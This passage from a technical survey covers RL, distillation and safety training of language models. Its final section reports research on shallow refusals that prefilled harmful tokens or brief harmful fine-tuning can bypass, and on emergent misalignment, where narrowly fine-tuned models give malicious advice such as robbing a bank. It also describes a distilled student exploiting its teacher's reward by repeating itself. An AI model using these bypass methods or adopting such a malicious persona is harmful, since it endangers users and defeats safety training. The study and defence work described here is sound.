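In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues give a more positive answer than the other controlled studies. They first made sure that a model could apply individual functions, then used RL to teach it to apply one function to the result of another. The trained model could handle combinations that it had not been trained on and that the starting model could not handle.

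Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found the opposite in a similar experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and renamed the numbers for every problem. "Evaluation" problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while "inversion" problems give the result and ask for the starting number. The SFT demonstrations worked forwards through the operations, backwards from the end, or in a mixture of both. RL then used longer problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on those longer problems.

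| SFT demonstrations | Problem type | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | Evaluation | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Forwards only | Inversion | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backwards only | Evaluation | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Backwards only | Inversion | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 94.1 |

RL greatly improved the backwards method on inversion problems. When the model knew both methods, it learned within about 40 updates to choose the right one for each problem. But no model discovered the method missing from its demonstrations through RL. The improvement also required RL on problems longer than those in SFT. After RL on problems as short as those in SFT, the backwards-only model's accuracy on long inversion problems fell from 38.9% to 25.6%.

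They then tested problems that chained several parts together, using each part's answer in the next. RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts when the SFT data included some two-part problems. If the SFT data contained only single-part problems, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part individually.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in several ways:

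- According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which had probably seen many combined functions in code and mathematics. RL may have strengthened a general habit of combining instead of creating one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used a pretrained model, but a small one, and their 20 passes of SFT on a rigid format may have weakened any such habit.
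- In the failed runs, RL started with problems of three to five parts. If Yuan and colleagues' training included combinations of just two functions, as the title suggests, their model had an easier first step. The failure would then be another case of RL data too far beyond what the model could do.
- With only 11 possible answers, a random guess is right 9% of the time. The scores of 10.7% to 11.9% in the table are close to that, so many of the rewards in those runs probably went to guesses, and gave RL little information about which steps to keep.

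No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The results of the other controlled studies are closer to Krishnamurthy and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues' models had already combined up to ten operations before RL extended the chains, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' model could merge steps only after it had seen them in sequence. Before starting RL, a developer who wants it to build longer solutions should therefore train the model on some short examples that combine steps, and measure how well it performs the primitives, the single steps a solution needs.

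### Moving the boundary with a teacher's help

If RL learns nothing from problems the model always fails, a few demonstrations on those problems might get it started. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training procedure around this idea. Each round has three steps:

1. They sample up to 256 answers to every training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
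2. They pick ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it still fails after 256, choosing those nearest to the two cut-offs. A teacher model writes worked solutions, and the student gets a small amount of SFT on them.
3. They run GRPO on a range of problems chosen so that many are hard but enough still produce some successes.

After three rounds on each of five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, and pass@1 improved for every model. With ordinary RL, pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points.

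Two of the three tests have 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score by 3.3 points. The gain also comes from the whole procedure. The teacher's solutions may have supplied methods that the student lacked, and RL may only have trained the student to use them reliably. The procedure is therefore a practical option for problems that the model never solves, but the result is not evidence that RL alone can solve them.

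### What survives of the two claims

RL can do more than reweight the complete answers a base model already gives, because it can reach answers the base model would not give in any practical number of samples. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, solutions that had not appeared in 1,024 attempts became common after RL, and Zhang and colleagues found similar gains just beyond the base model's range. RL can lengthen chains of known steps, merge known steps into shorter ones and learn which known method suits which problem.

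No study here shows RL supplying a step or method that the model lacked entirely. When Zhang and colleagues left a setting out of pre-training, or Krishnamurthy and colleagues left a method out of SFT, RL did not make up for the omission. These results don't prove that RL can never do so, but they give developers no reason to count on it.

The clearest positive results come from small models on artificial tasks, with 100 million parameters for the arithmetic puzzles and about 40 million for the letter language. The experiments on models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters also used artificial problems. The evidence that RL narrows the range of answers a model can reach comes from real benchmarks and larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but these models' pre-training data are unknown and most of the RL runs were modest. None of these studies tested a frontier model or the much longer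 RL runs used to train one.

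## Distillation: learning from another model

Distillation can give a model a step or method that it lacks completely, because the student learns from a teacher that already has it. None of the RL experiments did this. The teacher may be a larger model, a specialist of the same size or an earlier version of the student. What the student can learn depends largely on whether the teacher or the student writes the training answers.

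### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest method is SFT on the teacher's written answers. The developer needs only the text, so this works even with a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss with the teacher's answers as the demonstrations, and lowering it lowers the forward KL from the teacher to the student.

A developer who can run the teacher can instead have the student match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. At each state $s$ in the teacher's answer, the loss is

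$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v \mid s)\ln \pi(v \mid s)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that at one point in a solution the teacher gives "factor" 60% and "expand" 40%. A written answer contains only one of these words, so the student needs many answers to learn the split, while the probabilities give it immediately. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an American AI company, points out that sampled answers lead to the same objective on average. Matching probabilities therefore mainly removes noise. It also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

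Both procedures train the student only on states that the teacher reaches, so errors can compound as they do in any SFT. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers, so it gets the teacher's guidance on its own mistakes. One update has four steps:

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
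3. Each token gets its own advantage, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The student trains on the answer with an RL update, using these advantages in place of a verifier's reward.

In symbols, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the student is prompted to compute $4 + 3 \times 2$ and adds before multiplying. The table shows four tokens from its answer, with invented probabilities.

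| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| add | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

A verifier would mark 14 as wrong, and RL would make all four tokens less likely. The teacher's scores penalise "add", which is the mistake, but not 14, because 14 follows from what the student had already written.

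The student chooses "multiply" in the remaining 40% of its samples. The teacher gives that word a probability of 98%, so its advantage is $\ln(0.98/0.40)$, or +0.90. The average advantage over the student's own choices is $0.6 \times (-3.40) + 0.4 \times 0.90 = -1.68$. The reverse KL from the student to the teacher at that state is the negative of this average, so the update lowers the reverse KL.

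Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real answer. A 4-billion-parameter student was given a question about how many ice cubes remained whole in a hot frying pan, and it treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave its largest penalties to tokens that began the misguided phrases and did not penalize the wrong final answer.

An exact gradient for whole answers would also penalize each token for every later disagreement it leads to. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show why developers usually leave this out. The worst-case bound on the variance of the exact update grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, while the bound for the token-by-token update grows with the square. Doubling the length multiplies the first bound by 16 and the second by 4. The token-by-token update is biased because it ignores how a token affects later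 ones, but Thinking Machines Lab found no practical improvement from counting later tokens.

### Solutions the student would not have found

On the four-answer maths prompt, RL seldom reinforces answer D, the rare method, because the student seldom writes it. If the teacher usually uses D, the developer can show it to the student as often as they like through SFT on the teacher's answers. They can do the same with a method that the student would never write in any feasible number of samples.

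Yue and colleagues tested this along with their RL models by comparing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from R1, with its base model. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed above the base model's for every number of samples, unlike the curves of the RL-trained models. So the distilled model could solve problems that the base model could not with the same number of attempts. Wu and colleagues' comparison of SFT and RL on maths problems is consistent with this result.

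DeepSeek compared RL and distillation directly on Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of RL brought the base model to 47.0% on AIME 2024. SFT on about 800,000 samples from R1's training pipeline, with no RL on the student, brought the same base model to 72.6%. A developer with access to a strong reasoning model should therefore usually try distillation before RL on a small model. The distilled model still depended on RL indirectly, because R1 is a far larger model that had learned to reason through RL. The comparison doesn't count the compute used for that training.

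### What on-policy distillation costs

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares RL with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from a checkpoint already trained on a teacher model's answers. All scores are percentages, and GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPQA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
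| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. The report also cites the higher pass@64 as a sign of better exploration, but on a 30-problem test the difference between 90.0% and 93.3% is one problem. As with R1, the teacher's own RL also required computation.

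Thinking Machines Lab repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts with a teacher's answers brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. The lab then estimated how much computation different methods would need to reach about 70%, in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

| Next stage | AIME 2024 | Teacher's computation | Student's computation | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
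| More SFT, up to 2 million prompts | about 70% | 34 | 15 | Extrapolated from the trend up to 400,000 |
| RL | 68% | – | – | Qwen's run, at roughly the cost of the SFT row |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 | Measured score, calculated cost |

The lab concludes that SFT takes 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the teacher's answers already exist, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still has to generate them. Both ratios compare a distillation run that took place with an SFT run that did not. The lab calculated the compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B as the teacher in the experiment because it worked slightly better. The distillation run took only about 150 updates, so the finding that it needs little compute is more secure than the exact ratios.

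Another of the lab's experiments helps explain the saving. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 updates, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, and the lab estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computation overall. Most of the computation in RL had gone into searching for a better way to solve the problems. Once a teacher has found one, the student can learn it quickly because it gets a score on every token.

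The student also needs few prompts. The lab trained it on a single calculus problem for 20 updates, with 256 answers per update, and the student came close to its teacher's AIME score. One problem cannot teach much mathematics, so the student probably learned the teacher's general way of working and already had the knowledge to use it.

### Copying a teacher that is too far ahead

Early experiments with distillation were less encouraging. According to Thinking Machines Lab, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that a student can learn its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation of why training on unfamiliar facts leads a model to invent answers. A distilled model's fluency is therefore poor evidence that it has learned the teacher's knowledge, so developers need to test its factual accuracy separately.

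Written reasoning is easier to learn from than a bare answer because it shows the steps, but only if the student can carry them out. Suppose the teacher multiplies two four-digit numbers in a single step. A student too small to do that will learn to write a product there, but the product will often be wrong. The teacher's solution would need to break the multiplication into smaller steps, or the student would need a calculator. Foster and colleagues' main guarantee for imitation doesn't apply to such a student.

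Thinking Machines Lab preferred the 8-billion-parameter teacher, which is weak evidence that the strongest available teacher isn't always the best. A developer can test this with little compute by distilling from two or three teachers of different sizes on a sample of the prompts and comparing the students' accuracy.

### Why reverse KL adds little that is new

Unlike SFT on a teacher's answers, on-policy distillation trains on the student's own states but gives little help with a token that the student almost never chooses. Suppose that in the sum $4 + 3 \times 2$ the student gave "multiply" a probability of one in a million and "add" all the rest. The student would almost never sample "multiply", so the teacher would almost never score it.

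Calculating the KL over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling one token doesn't solve this. Let $q_v$ be the student's probability for token $v$ and $p_v$ the teacher's. The slope of each KL with respect to the student's score for that token, before the softmax, is

$$\text{reverse: } q_v\left(\ln\frac{q_v}{p_v} - \text{KL}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{forward: } q_v - p_v$$

where KL is the reverse KL at that state, here about 3.9. If the teacher gives "multiply" 98%, the slopes are about −0.000018 and −0.98. The forward KL therefore pushes the student towards "multiply" some 55,000 times as hard. The reverse KL has $q_v$ as a factor, so its push almost vanishes for any token the student has nearly ruled out.

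This is why Thinking Machines Lab describes SFT as adding new tokens to those the student can produce, and reverse-KL training as choosing among them. It is also a reason to run SFT on the teacher's answers first, as both Qwen and Thinking Machines Lab did. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, the student still writes the answers, but the loss is the forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one category. This loss pushes the student strongly towards tokens it was missing, at states it reaches in its own answers.

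Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether ordinary on-policy distillation lets a student solve new problems. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and other developers had made the two teachers by training the same checkpoint further with RL. Distilling from one teacher raised the student's average accuracy on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to that teacher's 39.3%.

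The gain shrank as the number of attempts grew, much as it does after RL. With 256 attempts per problem, each trained student solved some problems that the original had not. Cui and colleagues gave the original another 768 attempts at those problems and checked the reasoning by hand. After that, no problem remained that only a trained student could solve. In total, the original student solved 73 of the 90 problems and the trained students solved 65 and 63. Cui and colleagues don't describe giving the trained students extra attempts at the problems they had missed, so some of the apparent losses may be due to chance.

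Both teachers were trained by RL from the student's own checkpoint. RL tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, so these teachers may have had no new solutions to pass on, and the experiment does not show what a teacher with new methods could add. Qwen's teacher did not come from its student's checkpoint, but the student's pass@64 rose by only one problem. Until there is better evidence, a developer who needs a method the student lacks should teach it to the student with SFT, then use on-policy distillation to make it reliable.

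### When the teacher is a poor judge

In on-policy distillation the teacher has to judge text that it would not have written. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An RL View of OPD*, show that this makes the teacher a reward model in an exact sense. Take any fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the student before training. The quantity that distillation minimises is the average of

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_T} = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

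The average of the first logarithm on the right is the KL penalty from ordinary RL, with a coefficient of 1, and the other logarithm is the reward. The student is therefore rewarded for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. The student improves only if those tokens make better answers.

Experiments from 2026 showed that a student can exploit this reward by repeating itself, although Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable". The lab's reason is that a low reverse KL always means that the student's behaviour is likely under the teacher. But once an answer has repeated a sentence several times, another repetition is very predictable, so even a teacher that would not have started the loop gives its tokens high probabilities. Fu and colleagues print an example in which the student is stuck in a loop and the teacher gives token after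 token a high probability.

Cui and colleagues reproduced a complete collapse of this kind when they distilled Qwen3-4B into the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table shows the results, in per cent, on the same AIME problems.

| Model | Correct | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

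The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not reveal the fault, which was already visible before training. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's average score. The top-scoring tenth contained almost no correct answers and far more overlong and repetitive ones than the rest. In the successful runs, the highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct. A developer can run the same check before training by having the teacher score a few hundred of the student's answers and reading those that score highest.

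Removing answers that hit the length limit from the training data raised the student's average over four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers remained. Starting from a student that had already had SFT worked better, with an average of 16.4%, because that student seldom wrote the repetitive answers. Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, did not help. Their students averaged 10.4% and 10.5% and showed a similar fault.

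Fu and colleagues found other problems when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Most of the student's tokens received negative scores, so the few with positive scores, many of them filler words, had a large influence. The two models also split some text into tokens differently. The student produced the marker that opens a passage of reasoning as three tokens, but the teacher splits the same characters in another way. The teacher therefore gave the student's first token a very low probability, even though the marker's text was the same for both models.

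They tried ignoring such markers. Separately, they tried comparing the two models on the teacher's most likely tokens instead of only the token the student had sampled. The table gives average scores over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 36.4 |
| The same, ignoring mismatched markers | 40.7 |
| Comparing several tokens | 41.7 |
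| Comparing several tokens, ignoring mismatched markers | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

The 4-point gain from ignoring the markers is uncertain because most of it comes from one benchmark, AIME 2024, where the student solved eight problems instead of three. Still, the fix takes almost no effort. Even the best version closed only about half of the gap to the teacher, although the teacher was the same size and was trained from the same starting model with SFT.

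### Stored answers often work better than fresh ones

If a student's answers get worse during training, the teacher's feedback on them may get worse too. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple alternative. They sampled one answer per prompt from the student before training, had the teacher score those answers once, and reused the answers and scores throughout training. They used the same loss as on-policy distillation and recomputed the student's own probabilities at each step.

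Using stored answers gave better results than on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, and the differences in the other three were small. The models had 1.5 to 235 billion parameters, and all the training was on maths problems. Using stored answers also made training up to 11.4 times faster, because the student did not have to keep writing answers and the teacher did not have to keep scoring them.

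The largest reported gain, 13.6 points, is partly due to unequal length limits. On-policy distillation used answers of up to 16,000 tokens, while the stored answers stopped at 4,000. With a limit of 4,000 for both, the gain for the same pair of models was 9.5 points. That is still large, and a 14-billion-parameter student gained 13.1 points with equal limits.

Stored answers tended to help more when the student and teacher were less similar to begin with. To measure similarity, Zhao and colleagues took each model's 64 most likely next tokens at each position in the student's answers and calculated how many were on both lists. The correlation between this overlap and the gain from stored answers was −0.73. All 12 pairs with an overlap of 70% or less did better with stored answers. For the five pairs above 70%, the final difference was under 3 points in either direction. Overlap fell as teachers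 got bigger. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student had an overlap of 62.5% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 56.9% with a 235-billion-parameter one.

Their explanation is that the training text has to be familiar to both models. When the models differ a lot, the student's fresh answers get longer during training and fill up with repeated self-correction, which takes them further from anything the teacher would write. The stored answers are shorter and contain more tokens that the teacher prefers. Several further tests support this:

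- Stored answers from the teacher did worse than stored answers from the student, so the benefit does not come just from using a fixed dataset.
- Training on only the first quarter of each stored answer was slower and less accurate, even with the same total number of tokens. The student needs guidance on the later stages of its reasoning too.
- When a dissimilar pair switched from stored to fresh answers, the student's accuracy fell to what on-policy distillation alone had reached. When a similar pair switched, accuracy rose.

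Training on stored answers works well only if the student already writes reasonable solutions. When the student was a raw base model, stored answers gave worse results than fresh ones. Li and colleagues combined the two, generating new answers throughout training while continuing to train on all the earlier ones. Their loss was based on the squared difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities. This method matched ordinary on-policy distillation with a quarter as many batches of new answers.

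These results weaken the usual argument for on-policy training. The student benefits from feedback on the kinds of mistakes it makes, but in most of the pairs tested, answers from its starting version contain enough of those mistakes. Before generating fresh answers, a developer can measure the overlap by running each model once over a sample of answers.

### Getting past the teacher

The reward in Li and colleagues' formula also limits how good the student can become. Putting it into the reweighting formula for RL, with a KL coefficient of 1, gives an optimum of $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is $\pi_T$, so a student that learns perfectly becomes a copy of its teacher. This is fine for a company that wants a cheaper version of an existing model, but it doesn't give a laboratory with the strongest model a way to make a better one.

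Several laboratories deal with this by creating the teachers themselves. The 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, began with SFT. Its developers then trained separate copies, most of them with RL, on mathematics, programming, search, tool use, safety and other areas. Finally, the SFT model wrote answers to prompts from all these areas, and the specialist for each area scored the tokens. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares the student with the best teacher on each benchmark. These are six of the twelve:

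| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025, mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

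On all six benchmarks where an RL specialist was the best teacher, the student beat it or came within a point. Most of the margins are too small to show that the student surpassed its teachers, but a single model now had nearly all their strengths. The method worked less well on web research, where the best teacher came from SFT and the student closed only a third of the gap. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own starting version, and the score still fell by about 4 points.

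Any new ability in this arrangement comes from the specialists' RL, and distillation combines the results. Xiaomi's report suggests repeating the cycle by putting the combined model back into RL to produce better specialists. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the later MiMo-V2.5 also made the student less limited by its teacher during distillation itself. Its developers added a reward for the final result to the teacher's token scores, so the student could gain from a correct answer that its teacher would not have given. They also used a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers, to limit the student's drift on prompts where the specialists would lead it into unfamiliar text.

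Adding teachers doesn't have to increase the compute needed for each update. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, each prompt goes to only one of the twelve teachers, so the amount of scoring depends on the number of answers, not teachers. However, the developer must decide which teacher is relevant to each prompt. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats that choice, and conflicts between the behaviours different specialists have learned, as the central difficulty of the method.

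Specialists trained from the same model as the student seem to be much safer teachers than stronger models from elsewhere. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on the MiMo method, tested this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training was stable when the maths teacher had been trained from that same model with RL. With the much larger Qwen3-235B as the maths teacher, training became unstable, and it collapsed after about 18 updates when using a version of the loss that compares several tokens. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results on overlap. They found an overlap of 89% between a Nemotron student and the maths specialist that its developers had used. Fresh and stored answers both raised the student's score from 67.1% to 74.1%, just below the specialist's 74.4%.

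A student can also outperform a single teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter student trained with a modified form of distillation scored higher on a logic puzzle than its 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 64.5%. Training with plain on-policy distillation on the same task collapsed partway through and then recovered, but the student still scored below the teacher.

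### Learning from a weaker model

RL on a large model is expensive because the model has to write so many answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, propose running RL on a small model and transferring the improvement to a larger one. The larger model should not copy the small one, which may be worse even after RL. It learns instead from how RL changed the small model, which they measure for each token as

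$$\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If RL with a KL penalty reached its optimum on the small model, the identity behind DPO lets us recover the reward used in that training by comparing the model before and after RL. The large model then writes its own answers and trains on this reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it near its starting point.

Suppose RL raised the small model's chance of checking a result from 10% to 30%, and the large model already checks 50% of the time. Training the large model to copy the small one would pull it down towards 30%. But RL multiplied the small model's probability of checking by 3 and its probability of not checking by 0.78. Applying those factors to the large model's probabilities, then rescaling them to sum to 100%, raises its chance of checking to 79%.

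In the experiments, RL had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from this small model lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 56.7% to about 50%, while training the student on the change RL had made to the small model raised its score to 63.1%. The same method raised the score of Qwen3-4B, which started even further ahead of the small model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight GPUs. Feng and colleagues also report that running RL on the small model and then transferring the change worked better than running RL directly on the 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps.

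The two checkpoints have to be chosen with care. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applied differences between various pairs of models to the same Qwen3-8B student. The student's average score over eight sets of competition problems ranged from about 22%, using two ordinary Qwen3 models of different sizes, to about 45%, using a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RL. The same comparison with a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 28%. The difference between models of different sizes also reflects everything else that separates them, so there is no reason to expect it to act as a reward for good reasoning.

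## Unsafe behaviour: what each stage repairs and what survives

Most safety training makes a model less likely to give harmful answers but does not remove its ability to write them. Even at its optimum, RL with a KL penalty only multiplies each answer's probability by a positive number, so harmful answers become rare rather than impossible, and someone who samples enough answers will eventually get one. Harmful answers may also be far more likely when training did not cover the prompt or the partial answer the model is continuing.

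### Refusals that are only a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with the base models they came from. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate fell because, in ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the refused instructions. Safety training can therefore produce good safety scores by changing only how answers begin.

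Let $h$ be a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token. Then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking the first factor and leaving the second near 1. Qi and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The KL divergence between the chat and base models was much larger at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the chat model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time.

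Both SFT and RL leave this gap. In SFT, the people who write demonstrations refuse at the start, and nobody writes an answer that begins to help with a crime and then stops. In RL, the model learns from answers it samples itself. Nearly all of these soon open with a refusal, so the model seldom gets far enough into a harmful answer for a penalty to teach it to stop.

The proposed repair adds those states to the training data. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and fine-tuned the chat model on them. They also included the model's own answers to harmless requests, to preserve its other behaviour. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

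| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens already harmful | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens already harmful | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Later work extended refusals in other ways. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted markers of the assistant's turn and found that a model's internal activations at those markers separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The activations therefore contain the information needed to stop even when the model keeps writing.

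Deeper refusals still did not withstand deliberate retraining on harmful data. In the original chat model, six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. SFT on harmless summaries of dialogues also raised the rate, to 23.4%, although the same data barely affected a Gemma model.

Since these changes also fall mostly on the first tokens, Qi and colleagues tried protecting them. Their loss multiplies the usual SFT update for each token by

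$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $s_t$ is the state. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. They set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for tokens after the fifth. Once a token is ten times as likely as before, its weight is 0.02 near the start of an answer and 0.89 later on.

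Fine-tuning on the harmful examples with this loss produced a rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. Fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries with it produced 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with nearly the same summary quality. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can use such a loss for all its customers' training runs. The loss can't protect a model with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune those with the ordinary loss.

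### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

SFT on a narrow set of bad answers can change behaviour far outside that set. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Training on the same insecure code did not have this effect in ordinary tests when the requests gave a legitimate purpose for the code, such as teaching.

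Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments. In one that the paper cites, a 14-billion-parameter model gave coherent but misaligned answers 40% of the time.

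RL can cause misalignment too. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned in many of the same ways, although the grader supplied only a score. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, probably because a safety-trained model samples fewer harmful answers for RL to reinforce. They did not see this difference with SFT. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found the same protection in one of its environments, where 7-billion-parameter base models learned harmful exploits through RL while chat models of the same size learned few or none.

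Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activations into separate features. One feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious one more likely because this is an easy way to lower the loss. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad, too little for their tests to show any misaligned answers, so it may be useful as an early warning.

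Misalignment from narrow training spreads unevenly across prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a test prompt before the training partly predict how misaligned its answers to that prompt will be afterwards.

Reversing the effect took little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 updates of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they fine-tuned it on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

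Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust such quick repairs are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Their experiments do not overturn OpenAI's result, because they used a different model and different data. Still, anyone testing such a repair should match the good and bad answers in length.

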